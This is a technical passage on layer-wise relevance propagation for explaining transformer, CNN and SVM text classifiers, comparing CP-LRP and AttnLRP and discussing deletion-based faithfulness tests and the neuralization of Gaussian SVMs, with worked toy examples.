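When the variance is 1 and the normalization layer's constant ε (unrelated to the epsilon rule) is 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the relevance passes through the layer. This is because doubling the input also doubles its standard deviation, so the output hardly changes and the gradient in that direction is nearly zero. Attention heads also fail to conserve relevance, by an amount that depends on how the attention logits vary together with the token vectors.

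### CP-LRP holds the attention weights fixed

Ali and colleagues treat the attention weights and the standard deviations as constants during the backward pass. Later papers call their method CP-LRP, for conservative propagation. With A constant, the attention output is a weighted sum of the values, and the epsilon rule applies. Leaving out the stabilizer, coordinate p of the value at position i gets

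R(vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ (Aⱼᵢ vᵢₚ / Oⱼₚ) × R(Oⱼₚ).

Queries and keys receive no relevance. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* points out that this is the same as the LSTM rule, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal. The rule is also easy to program by blocking gradients through the attention weights and the standard deviations, then computing gradient times input.

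Ali and colleagues tested each half of the method separately. They started with a text of only placeholder tokens, restored the real words from the highest score to the lowest, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability. On SST-2, the two-class version of SST, gradient times input scored 0.847 and the full method scored 0.908. The normalization rule alone scored 0.907, and the attention rule alone scored 0.855. On IMDB, a collection of longer movie reviews, the attention rule alone scored 0.911, slightly worse than the 0.920 for gradient times input. Nearly all the improvement therefore came from the normalization rule, and these experiments are only weak evidence for holding the attention weights fixed.

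### AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, keep the normalization rule but replace the treatment of attention. A value counts for little if its attention weight is near zero, so they want the explanation to cover how the network arrived at the weights. Their rule splits the relevance of a product equally between its factors. For the attention output, this gives

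R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ Aⱼᵢ vᵢₚ R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ + ε),

R(vᵢₚ) = Σⱼ Aⱼᵢ vᵢₚ R(Oⱼₚ) / (2Oⱼₚ + ε).

The weights and the values each end up with half of the total. The half that belongs to the weights then passes back through the softmax:

R(Zⱼᵢ) = Zⱼᵢ × (R(Aⱼᵢ) − Aⱼᵢ Σₖ R(Aⱼₖ)).

The relevance of each logit is finally split equally between the query and the key.

The softmax step doesn't conserve relevance. When all N logits are zero, softmax still returns 1/N for each, and Achtibat and colleagues compare this to a bias that absorbs part of the relevance.

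A small example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose one position attends to two words, "awful" with a value of 4 and "food" with a value of 0. The logits are 2.1 and 1, which give weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so the output is 0.75 × 4 = 3. A word's leave-one-out score is how much the output falls when that word is removed. Without "awful", all the attention goes to "food" and the output falls to 0, so the score of "awful" is 3. Without "food", all the attention goes to "awful" and the output rises to 4, so the score of "food" is −1.

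| Word | Leave-one-out | CP-LRP | AttnLRP, value | AttnLRP, attention logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 0.79 |
| food | −1 | 0 | 0 | −0.38 |

CP-LRP gives "awful" exactly the right score but leaves out the effect of "food", which draws attention away from "awful". AttnLRP includes this effect with the correct sign but understates the effects of both words. Its scores sum to 1.91 instead of 3 because of the softmax step. Half of each logit's relevance also goes to the query, which belongs to the attending position, so a word can receive relevance for attending as well as for being attended to.

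Achtibat and colleagues found a clear advantage for their own method, AttnLRP, on LLaMa 2-7b. They deleted words from IMDB reviews given to the model, starting once with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two curves. AttnLRP scored 2.50, CP-LRP 1.72 and gradient times input 0.12. The gap was larger in a question-answering test on Mixtral 8x7b, which sends each token to a few of its subnetworks and so adds further softmax and product steps. The highest-scoring token lay in the correct answer for 96% of questions with AttnLRP and 50% with CP-LRP. The figures were 94% and 91% on Flan-T5-XL, which has ordinary attention layers.

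Another group, which included some of the same researchers, found that the ranking depends on the model. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, they explained why a model preferred a singular verb to a plural one, or the reverse. The grammatical subject should determine this choice, so they checked whether the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

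| Model | AttnLRP | LRP with attention fixed | Gradient alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.775 | 0.688 | 0.775 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.705 | 0.738 | 0.592 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.884 | 0.690 | 0.283 |

AttnLRP did best on Llama, tied with the size of the gradient on BERT, and did worse than the simpler rule on GPT-2. The researchers could not explain the reversal, since the models have mostly similar components. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb does so because of the subject, which seems plausible but may not be true for every sentence.

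### Agreement with leave-one-out scores

You, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*, compared the two methods on sentiment classifiers built from BERT-base, a 12-layer transformer. They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the classifier's score, and computed the correlation between these changes and the relevance scores within each text. They also ran a deletion test, in which they removed tokens from lowest to highest score and then from highest to lowest, and took the difference between the two results. In both columns, higher is better:

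| Data and method | Correlation with leave-one-out | Deletion difference |
|---|---|---|
| SST, AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 |
| SST, CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| SST, leave-one-out itself | 1 | 0.78 |
| IMDB, AttnLRP | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| IMDB, CP-LRP | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| IMDB, leave-one-out itself | 1 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP's relevance scores match the effects of removing single words much more closely than AttnLRP's do, but AttnLRP does slightly better when many words are removed. On IMDB, the two methods have almost the same correlation, and CP-LRP does slightly better on deletion.

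Leave-one-out, which ranks words by their true individual effects, gave a worse deletion result than either version of LRP, and on IMDB its result was less than half as good. If a long review contains five complaints, removing any one of them may change the prediction very little, so all five get low leave-one-out scores. LRP can still assign relevance to each. Leave-one-out scores measure the effect of removing a single word, while deletion tests remove many, so a method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. Even a correlation of 0.52 is modest, so CP-LRP scores are no substitute for removing words one at a time to measure their individual effects.

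You et al. suspect that AttnLRP's softmax rule causes the error, because it is a linear approximation around the current logits and can be inaccurate when removing a token changes the attention weights a lot. They tested this by switching individual layers of AttnLRP to CP-LRP's treatment. Switching the middle and later layers improved the correlation with leave-one-out most, with peaks around layers 6 and 10 on SST. But the switch removes both the softmax step and the equal split between weights and values, so the experiment doesn't show which of them causes the error.

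They acknowledge that the study covers only BERT, a small linear attention network and a worked example, under one set of LRP design choices, and does not exhaustively test alternative propagation rules. Masking a token may also produce an input unlike anything in the training data, which would make the leave-one-out scores a doubtful reference.

### The same function with different scores

Implementation invariance requires that two networks that compute the same function get the same explanation. Leave-one-out scores meet this requirement because they depend only on a network's inputs and outputs. You et al. prove that AttnLRP's product rule violates it, using the function x₁x₂x₃ with inputs 2, 3 and 4.

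Suppose a network multiplies 2, 3 and 4 to get 24, and each multiplication splits its relevance equally between its two factors. If the network computes 2 × 3 first, the 4 gets 12, and the 2 and 3 split the other 12 to get 6 each. If it computes 3 × 4 first, the 2 gets 12, and the 3 and 4 get 6 each.

| Method | 2 | 3 | 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
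| Equal split, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, either grouping | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Gradient times input, either grouping | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

In this example, the methods that ignore the grouping don't conserve relevance, while the equal split conserves it but depends on the grouping. If the 4 is the signal and the other two numbers are gates, the gate rule assigns the full relevance of 24 to the 4 under either grouping, but someone has to decide beforehand which factor is the signal.

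To test whether this matters outside arithmetic, You and colleagues built two small image classifiers with the same weights. Both used attention without a softmax, so the matrix products could be grouped either way. One network computed (QKᵀ)V and the other Q(KᵀV), where Q, K and V are the matrices of queries, keys and values. Their outputs were identical, but the correlation between their AttnLRP scores was only 0.79. In a real transformer, the softmax between the two products prevents this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't measure how large the problem is in BERT.

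Invariance alone doesn't make an explanation good, either. In the same experiment, integrated gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, gave identical scores for both networks, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out.

The text CNN from the previous section avoids the problem when its relevance scores equal gradient times input, because the gradient depends only on the function and not on how the network computes it. The other rules lack this protection, which is a reason to be cautious about any surrogate, since whoever trains it also chooses how it is built.

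One remedy is to merge layers before propagating relevance. Image networks often contain batch normalization, which at test time only rescales and shifts its input by fixed amounts. Folding it into the neighbouring convolution leaves the network's function unchanged, and LRP then gives the same scores whether or not the original network had a separate layer for it. The three-factor product can be merged in a similar way. Achtibat and colleagues derived their equal split for any number of factors, so a single three-way product would give each factor 8, regardless of how the factors were originally grouped.

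Merging only removes the differences inside the merged block, and relevance can still depend on where the block is chosen to begin and end. A whole attention block also contains a softmax, so it can't collapse into one linear layer or one product. It would need a new rule, which could reintroduce the error of approximating the softmax. You et al. call merging larger attention blocks a promising fix, but they have not built or tested such a block.

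### Software and newer variants

LXT is the software library for AttnLRP from the method's developers. It replaces parts of a model's code with versions that propagate relevance, so it needs adapting to each type of model. According to its documentation, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use, so a company would want to check this before deploying it.

A lighter approach gets the same scores from ordinary gradients. For a product ab, the software computes 0.5ab + 0.5ab and blocks the gradient through the second term. This halves the gradient without changing the output, so multiplying the gradient by the input splits the relevance equally between a and b. In the tests in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, this approach ran 1.8 to 2 times as fast as LXT on BERT-base.

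Lee and Millan Arias (2025) introduced DynamicLRP in *Always Keep Your Promises*. It attaches rules to elementary operations, such as additions and matrix products, instead of to whole layers. Deep learning software already records these operations in a graph to compute gradients. With rules for 47 operations, DynamicLRP covered 99.92% of the 31,465 nodes in the graphs of 15 models, including speech and image models, without model-specific code.

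The main difficulty is that LRP needs the values of a and b to divide the relevance of a + b between them, but the software doesn't store these values because the gradient of a sum doesn't depend on them. DynamicLRP leaves a placeholder, called a promise, and continues backward through the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then completes the division.

Coverage only means that a rule exists for the operation. For addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance among the terms in proportion to their absolute values. This has the same flaw that Bach and colleagues exposed with their counterexample, where the total is right but a term that lowered the output can appear to support it. An operation-level method also takes its groupings from the program's code, so it does not restore implementation invariance.

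Researchers still disagree about how to handle attention. *Playing the network backward* mentions DAVE, a 2026 method for image transformers that holds the attention weights fixed, as CP-LRP does. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) instead splits relevance among the query, key and value paths using adjustable weights that add up to 1. CP-LRP's treatment of attention corresponds to weights of 0, 0 and 1, and AttnLRP's to ¼, ¼ and ½.

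Their method did well on IMDB reviews with Llama-3.1-8B. When they blanked out the highest-scoring tokens, the average probability of the correct answer was 69%, compared with 84% for random tokens and 83% for gradient times input. When they kept only the highest-scoring tokens, the average probability was over 99%, compared with 86% for random ones. Their main comparison includes neither CP-LRP nor AttnLRP, so it doesn't show whether an adjustable split is better than either fixed one.

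Word position is another open problem. Transformers need extra information about token order, which many models supply by adding a position vector to each word embedding. Ali and colleagues compute relevance for this sum, so a word's score includes whatever its position contributed. *Revisiting LRP* (NeurIPS 2025) argues that earlier rules for transformers overlook position altogether and therefore violate conservation.

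Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, had the same difficulty with classifiers built on the language models Pythia and Gemma 2. The input is a list of gene names, ordered from most to least active, and the classifier predicts the cell type. Biologists know marker genes for many cell types, and LRP ranked these genes well above chance. For the finer cell types, it also ranked them higher when the prediction was correct than when it was wrong. But relevance was concentrated near the start of the list, where the most active genes are. LRP scores alone could not show whether the classifier relied on those genes themselves or partly on their position.

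## Testing word scores by deleting words

Conservation is a weak check on a set of word scores, because different propagation rules can satisfy it and still rank the words differently. A deletion test compares the scores with the classifier's behaviour. The tester computes the scores once on the intact document, deletes the words one at a time in order of score, and reruns the classifier after each deletion. The tester then plots the classifier's score, or its accuracy over many documents, against the number of deleted words.

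If the ranking is good, deleting the top-ranked words first makes the curve drop steeply. Almost any deletion does some damage, so the tester also needs a curve for words deleted in random order for comparison, and preferably one for a rival method.

### Deleting words from "the awful food"

The toy network gave this review a complaint score of 3.5. Setting one word's embedding to zero at a time gives these results:

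| Deleted word | Filter A | Filter B | Score | Fall in score | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 2.5 | 3.5 | | |
| awful | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| food | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 |
| the | 3 | 2 | 4 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The relevance scores are exactly right for "food" and "the" but too low for "awful". They predict the fall in the complaint score on the assumption that each filter's maximum stays at the same window. Filter B's maximum was 2.5, at "the awful", and "awful" contributed 2 of that. If the maximum had stayed there, deleting "awful" would have lowered it to 0.5. But "food" still gives filter B a value of 1 at the window "awful food", so the maximum moves there. Because filter B has an output weight of −1, this higher value lowers the complaint score by an extra 0.5.

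The result also depends on how the word is deleted. Cutting out "awful" and closing the gap creates a new window, "the food", which gives filter A a value of 1 and filter B a value of 1.5. The score then falls by 3, to 0.5, instead of by 2.5. Most deletion tests on text CNNs zero the word's embedding, which avoids creating new neighbours. Tests on transformers can instead hide the word from the attention mechanism, as *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) does, which leaves the positions of the other words unchanged.

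### Two orders and the area measures

Deleting the most relevant words first should make the class score drop sharply early on. Deleting the least relevant words first should keep the score high for longer, or even raise it, because words that count against the class are deleted first. In the toy review, deleting "awful", then "food", then "the" gives scores of 1, −0.5 and 0, while the reverse order gives 4, 2 and 0.

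The usual summary of such a curve is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average fall over all N steps:

AOPC = (1/N) Σᵢ [f(x) − f(x without the first i words in the order)].

Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, call this measure comprehensiveness when the most relevant words are deleted first and sufficiency when the least relevant are. High comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good. The toy review has a comprehensiveness of (2.5 + 4 + 3.5)/3 = 3.33 and a sufficiency of 1.5, while a random order averages 2.5. These figures depend on how ties are broken, because "awful" and "food" have equal relevance and putting "food" ahead of "awful" changes them to 3.17 and 1.83. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* combines the two orders in one number, the symmetric relevance gain, which measures the gap between their curves.

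An insertion test starts from a blank text and restores the most relevant words first. It passes through the same partial texts as deleting the least relevant words first, but in reverse order. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) shows that the area from one test determines the area from the other if both use the same replacement for missing features. Insertion adds information only when the replacements differ. Researchers working with images, for example, often delete pixels by setting them to zero but insert them into a blurred copy of the picture.

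Areas from different models are hard to compare. Edin and colleagues illustrate this with two linear models of four inputs, all equal to 1. The first has weights of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Scoring each input by weight times input gives its exact contribution in both models, so neither set of scores could be improved, but comprehensiveness is 0.75 for the first model and 0.90 for the second. The second value is higher only because that model puts most of its weight on one input. The differences are larger in real classifiers. On short Yelp reviews, the best attainable value was around 0.3 for one network and 0.8 for another.

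Their remedy is to search for the orders with the lowest and highest AOPC and rescale:

normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest).

For the toy review, the limits are 1.5 and 3.33, so the order starting with "food" gets 0.91 and the one starting with "awful" gets 1. Rescaling hardly changed the ranking of explanation methods within a model, but it often changed the ranking of models. For sufficiency on longer Yelp reviews, the rank correlation between the raw and rescaled results was 0.97 for methods and 0.47 for models. Raw areas are therefore reasonable for comparing LRP with another method on the same network, but a poor basis for deciding which of two networks has more faithful explanations.

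### The newsgroup experiments

Arras and colleagues brought the deletion test to text in their first newsgroup paper, which had two experiments. In the longer follow-up, Arras and colleagues added a third and ran all of them on networks with one-word, two-word and three-word filters. They used the 4,963 test posts with at least 100 tokens and deleted up to 50 words from each, by setting the embeddings to zero. The three experiments differed in the posts, the class explained and the order:

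| Posts | Class explained | Deleted first | Effect of a good ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly classified | True topic | Highest scores | Accuracy falls |
| Misclassified | True topic | Lowest scores | Accuracy rises |
| Misclassified | Predicted topic | Highest scores | Accuracy rises |

This test is better than most because it includes misclassified posts. If LRP finds the words that misled the network, deleting them should correct some of its mistakes, and it did. In all three experiments, deleting words by LRP score changed accuracy more than deleting them by sensitivity analysis score or at random (averaged over ten runs).

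Sensitivity analysis beat random deletion in the first experiment but did worse than random in the second. Its scores have no sign, so the lowest scores go to words with almost no effect, and words that count against the true topic score higher. Deleting the fifty lowest-scoring words therefore corrects fewer mistakes than deleting fifty at random.

In the first experiment, the networks with two-word and three-word filters lost accuracy faster than the network with one-word filters. Arras and colleagues take this as weak evidence that the larger filters respond to combinations of words, since deleting one word also disturbs the meaning of its neighbours.

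The experiments are good evidence that LRP's signs and rankings carry information about this kind of network, but they are less informative about whether LRP is the best available method. With a small ε, its scores estimate the effect of zeroing an embedding, which is how the test deletes words. Leave-one-out scores would have been a stronger baseline. Edin and colleagues mention a more general objection, that a perturbation test is itself a kind of attribution method and may only measure how closely other methods resemble it.

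Accuracy is also a coarse measure. It changes only when a different topic gets the highest score, so deleting a word can lower a topic's score a lot without changing the accuracy curve.

### The explanatory power index

Arras and colleagues didn't run the deletion test on their SVM, because removing a word from a bag-of-words has a different effect from zeroing an embedding. To compare the two models without deleting words, they proposed an explanatory power index, which measures how well the relevance scores summarize a document.

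The first step is to turn each test post into a summary vector. For the CNN, every coordinate of every word's embedding is multiplied by its own relevance, and the results are added over the words:

dᵢ = Σₜ Rᵢ,ₜ xᵢ,ₜ.

For the SVM, the summary vector is simply the list of relevance scores, with one coordinate per vocabulary word. Arras and colleagues scaled the vectors to length 1 and split the posts into two halves. They then classified each post in one half by a vote among its K nearest neighbours in the other. They averaged the accuracy over ten random splits and reported the best value over K:

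| Summary vector | CNN with two-word filters | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| LRP, one score per coordinate | 0.8076 | not applicable |
| LRP, one score per word | 0.7847 | 0.7978 |
| Sensitivity analysis, best version | 0.7993 | 0.7837 |
| TF-IDF weights, no classifier | 0.6816 | 0.7592 |
| Equal weights, no classifier | 0.6208 | 0.6669 |

They concluded that the CNN has more explanatory power, based on its score of 0.8076 against 0.7978. The difference is significant at the 0.10 level, which is looser than the usual 0.05.

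The two kinds of summary vector are in different spaces, which is a better reason for doubt than the significance level. The CNN's vectors have 300 coordinates, and posts with related words are close together even if they have no words in common. The SVM's have 70,631, and "orbit" is no closer to "spacecraft" than to "antibiotics". The rows without a classifier show how much the space matters, because the bag-of-words does better there by 0.05 to 0.08, several times the gap between the CNN and the SVM.

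The CNN's lead also depends on using a separate score for each embedding coordinate, which readers never see. With one score per word, as in highlighted text, the SVM does better.

The scores explain each model's predicted class, so the summary vectors contain much information about that prediction. A vector that recorded only the predicted topic would already allow an accuracy of about 0.80, the accuracy of both models. An index close to 0.80 could therefore mostly reflect the classifiers' accuracy, and it is weak evidence of whether a person would find one model easier to understand.

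### Is a text with missing words a fair test?

A review with its ten strongest words blanked out is unlike anything in the training data. If the classifier's score drops, the cause might be the lost information or just the unfamiliar input. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) reject this version of the objection in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. They argue that, for a given trained model, replacing the words is unambiguously what caused the drop. A different model, one that had seen blanked texts in training, might respond differently.

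They think a stronger objection is that people expect an explanation to reflect what a model learned from data, but the model's response to blanks may instead depend on its random starting weights. Their example is a BERT classifier trained on single words from a sentiment dictionary. Replacing the word with a mask token always produces the same input, a lone mask, which never occurred in training. Every word's importance is then measured against the model's output for that input, which the training data did not determine. They call such explanations "socially misaligned".

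One solution is to include texts with missing words in training. Each training batch contains every text twice, once intact and once with only 5% to 50% of its tokens, chosen at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points on average over six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. But it requires retraining, so a bank that used it to explain a classifier already in use would be explaining a different model.

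Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure the problem by how far blanking shifts the overall mix of predicted classes. Suppose a classifier labels half of all intact reviews as bad, but 80% of the same reviews once random words are blank. Their measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mixes, is

0.8 ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.19.

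The measured bias would be zero if blanking parts of the input left the mix of predicted classes unchanged. A linear transformation of the model's output scores can correct the shift without changing the model. It is fitted so that predictions on blanked inputs match those on intact ones, and has only six parameters when there are two classes. In tests on medical images, questions and tables, this correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did. Changing the replacement value gave inconsistent results.

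Such a small correction works, which suggests that much of the bias is a drift toward one class. This is encouraging for comparisons between methods on the same network, because the drift affects every curve, including the one for random deletion. But the correction also slightly changes the classifier, even on intact texts.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) includes the training requirement in its definition of faithfulness, which has two conditions. "Agreement" requires the change predicted by the scores to match the observed change within a stated tolerance. The toy network's scores for "food" and "the" meet this condition at any tolerance, but the score for "awful" meets it only if the tolerance is at least 0.5. "Validity" requires the model to have been trained on the altered state, or regularized for it. They built a language model,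 Steerling-8B, that learns by filling in masked tokens, so a mask is a familiar input that marks missing information.

By this standard, zeroing a word's vector is generally not a valid deletion, and Madsen and colleagues list zero vectors among the replacements that fall outside the training distribution. The newsgroup CNN is a partial exception because Arras and colleagues gave zero vectors to words that word2vec doesn't cover, so its training data included inputs much like deleted words. But those zero vectors appeared wherever there was an unknown word. The test zeroes up to 50 of the most important words, which is half the text in the shortest posts.

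I would be wary of treating validity as all or nothing.

Blanking three words in a long post leaves it much closer to the training data than blanking fifty does, so the early part of a deletion curve is more reliable than the end.

### Words that depend on each other

Deleting a word also affects the words around it. Xiong, Ni'mah and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Deeper into Deep Learning Model*, object that a drop in accuracy may come from a broken phrase rather than the loss of the deleted word. Deletion can also understate a word's importance if another word is redundant with it. Edin and colleagues use a model that returns 1 if either of two inputs is present. When both are present, deleting one changes nothing, but deleting both lowers the output by 1. Scores that match the single deletions must both be 0, so they can't add up to the 1 needed to match the joint deletion.

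Deleting words cumulatively partly accounts for two words being redundant, because the curve drops once both are gone. It still can't show which words acted together.

Xiong and colleagues do not delete words. In one experiment, they set the same embedding coordinates to zero in every word of a Yelp review, starting with those that had the highest total relevance. Removing 50 coordinates chosen by LRP cut a CNN's accuracy on positive reviews to 44.5%, compared with 98% for coordinates chosen by the signed gradient and 99.5% for random ones. On negative reviews, accuracy stayed at 99.05% whether the coordinates were chosen by LRP or at random. A network that labels a review negative whenever it finds no positive evidence would produce this pattern, but the researchers did not test that explanation.

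The approach leaves every phrase in place, but readers can't interpret an individual embedding coordinate. Good results show that LRP finds coordinates the network relies on, which supports the word scores only indirectly.

### Tests that disagree about the best method

*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) compared six measures by how reliably they ranked relatively faithful scores above random ones. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness did best and needed fewer runs of the model. But this is an easy test, and measures that pass it can still rank serious methods differently. In the BERT comparison, for instance, leave-one-out scores did worse on deletion than either version of LRP.

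Some of the disagreement comes from flaws in the measures. One type of test keeps each word at random, with a probability equal to its score, to avoid a sharp cut between kept and deleted words. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher average scores then keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. To correct for this, they raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, if two words have scores of 0.8 and 0.6, squaring them lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.5. With this correction, their own gradient-based method did well on comprehensiveness in tests on Llama and Mistral models, but no method dominated on sufficiency.

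Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) used a different kind of test in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. They fed word scores from a translation model into a smaller student model and measured how much the student's translations improved. Scores from attention weights were among the most helpful, while gradient times input gave smaller and less consistent gains. But the student was also a transformer, and the most helpful scores tended to be those a transformer could most easily learn to reproduce. The ranking may therefore reflect what is useful to a student more than what the original model relied on.

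A method can also be trained to score well on this test. For image classifiers, Møller and colleagues train a second network to produce rankings with the largest possible insertion area. Even an optimal ranking gives the best set of features at every size only if each best set contains the next smaller one, and redundant or interacting words can break that condition. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cautions that a learned explainer is an additional model that itself needs checking. A large insertion area is weak evidence for a method trained to maximize it, so results on other measures are more useful, and Møller and colleagues report that their method also performs well on those.

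## Explaining a support vector machine without a surrogate

Many SVMs can be explained without a surrogate, which would be another model to check. A linear SVM's score can be divided directly among the words, and neuralization makes it possible to apply LRP to an SVM with a Gaussian kernel.

### Linear SVMs on a bag-of-words

Arras and colleagues explained their newsgroup SVM by giving each word in a post the relevance

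Rᵢ = wᵢxᵢ + b/D.

Here wᵢ is the word's weight for the topic, xᵢ is its TF-IDF value, b is the bias and D is the number of different words in the post. The shares add up exactly to the score.

The general formula in Bach and colleagues divides the bias by the number of coordinates, which here is the size of the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 70,631 words and a post that uses 100 of them, over 99.8% of the bias would go to words that aren't in the post. Dividing by D, the number of different words in the post, avoids this, but it makes the sign of a word's relevance depend on the length of the post. Suppose the bias is −1 and a word contributes 0.05. Its relevance is −0.05 in a post with 10 different words and 0.04 in a post with 100. The ranking within a post is the same with or without the bias, so for highlighted text it seems better to leave the bias out and report it separately.

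A word's share also differs from the effect of deleting it, because Arras and colleagues scale each document's vector to length 1. For example, a document might have two words with equal TF-IDF values, weights of 3 and −1, and no bias. After scaling, both values are 0.71, so the shares are 2.12 and −0.71 and the score is 1.41. Deleting the second word raises the first word's value to 1 and the score to 3. That increase of 1.59 is more than twice the size of the deleted word's share.

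### Linear SVMs on averaged embeddings

A linear score also separates the words that averaging has mixed together. If xₜ is the embedding of word t in a review of T words,

f = w·(1/T)Σₜ xₜ + b = Σₜ (w·xₜ + b)/T,

so word t gets (w·xₜ + b)/T.

Suppose a linear SVM with w = (−1, 2) and b = −1 scores "the awful food", with the same embeddings as before: (0.5, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1). Their average is (0.5, 1), and the score is −0.5 + 2 − 1 = 0.5, which makes the review a complaint. The last column shows how far the score falls if we remove a word and average the other two:

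| Word | w·xₜ | Share | Fall when removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| awful | 4 | 1 | 1.25 |
| food | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Total | 4.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When a word is removed, the score falls by (w·xₜ − m)/(T − 1), where m is the average of w·xₜ over the review. Ranking the words by this fall gives the same order as ranking them by share, but the fall is zero when w·xₜ equals m, rather than when the share is zero. "Food" has a share of 0, yet removing it raises the score because it supports the complaint less than the average word in the review does.

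Both rankings depend only on w·xₜ, which is the same in every review. Anyone with the weights and the embeddings can therefore sort the whole vocabulary by w·xₜ to get a global explanation without running the SVM on any documents.

*Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) is a precedent for dividing an averaged vector in this way. It explains linear SVMs on Fisher vectors, which average the features of many small image regions. Each coordinate first receives its term in the score plus an equal part of the bias, and the epsilon rule then divides each coordinate's share among the regions. The paper uses the epsilon rule because these features, like word embeddings, can be negative. On the toy review, this procedure gives −0.33 for "the", 1 for "awful" and −0.17 for "food". These scores differ from the earlier ones only because the epsilon rule splits the bias in proportion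 to the embedding values. If positive and negative values nearly cancel in some coordinate, those proportions become huge, so splitting the bias equally among the words is safer.

### A Gaussian SVM as a three-layer network

Write x for the averaged vector of a review, uᵢ for the support vectors of the positive class, here complaints, and uⱼ for those of the negative class, here praise. Leaving out the bias, the score is f = P − N, where

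P = Σᵢ αᵢ exp(−γ‖x − uᵢ‖²) and N = Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−γ‖x − uⱼ‖²).

Bley and colleagues build the first layer of their network from pairs of opposite support vectors. Each pair has a linear unit,

zᵢⱼ = (x − mᵢⱼ)·wᵢⱼ + (1/γ) log(αᵢ/αⱼ),

where wᵢⱼ = 2(uᵢ − uⱼ) and mᵢⱼ is the midpoint of the pair. The first term equals ‖x − uⱼ‖² − ‖x − uᵢ‖², so it is positive when the review is closer to the complaint than to the praise. The second term adjusts for the weights of the two support vectors.

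The second layer takes a smooth maximum over the complaints, and the third takes a smooth minimum over the praise:

hⱼ = (1/γ) log Σᵢ exp(γzᵢⱼ),

g = −(1/γ) log Σⱼ exp(−γhⱼ).

To see what this computes, write kᵢ and kⱼ for the two kernel values. Then exp(γzᵢⱼ) = αᵢkᵢ/(αⱼkⱼ). Summing over i gives hⱼ = (1/γ) log[P/(αⱼkⱼ)], and summing over j gives

g = (1/γ) log(P/N).

The logarithm is positive exactly when P is greater than N, so g and f have the same sign for every input. A positive bias adds to P, and a negative one adds its absolute value to N.

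The two outputs still behave differently away from the boundary. When a review is far from every support vector, P and N are both close to zero, so f is nearly flat. The ratio P/N can still be large and change steadily with the input, so g has a more useful gradient.

*Evaluating robustness of support vector machines with the Lagrangian dual approach* (Liu, Gu and Qin, 2023) also writes SVMs as networks, for linear, polynomial, sigmoid and Gaussian kernels, to prove that small changes to an input can't flip its label. These networks reproduce f itself. For the Gaussian kernel, the network squares the differences between the input and each support vector, adds up the squares and applies an exponential. Using the epsilon rule on this network would split the credit from a similar complaint in proportion to the squared differences, so the coordinates where the review least resembles the complaint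 would get the most credit for the match. The network of Bley and colleagues avoids this problem because its first layer compares two support vectors and is linear in x.

### From the output back to the coordinates

The backward pass first divides g among the pairs:

Rᵢⱼ = pᵢ pⱼ g.

Here pᵢ is a softmax of zᵢⱼ over the complaints, and pⱼ is a softmax of −hⱼ over the praise. A constant β sets how much of the weight goes to the strongest support vectors. A very large β gives all the weight to a single pair, and a very small β spreads it equally over all pairs. Bley and colleagues recommend β = γ, which makes pᵢ the fraction of P that comes from support vector i and pⱼ the fraction of N that comes from support vector j.

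The next step treats pᵢ and pⱼ as constants and gives the coordinates

E = Σᵢⱼ pᵢpⱼ (x − η mᵢⱼ) ⊙ wᵢⱼ,

where ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The constant η, between 0 and 1, moves the point of comparison from the origin to the midpoint between the two support vectors. With η = 0 and β = γ, the result is gradient times input on g. With η = 1, a coordinate gets positive relevance if the review is closer to the complaints than to the praise in that coordinate.

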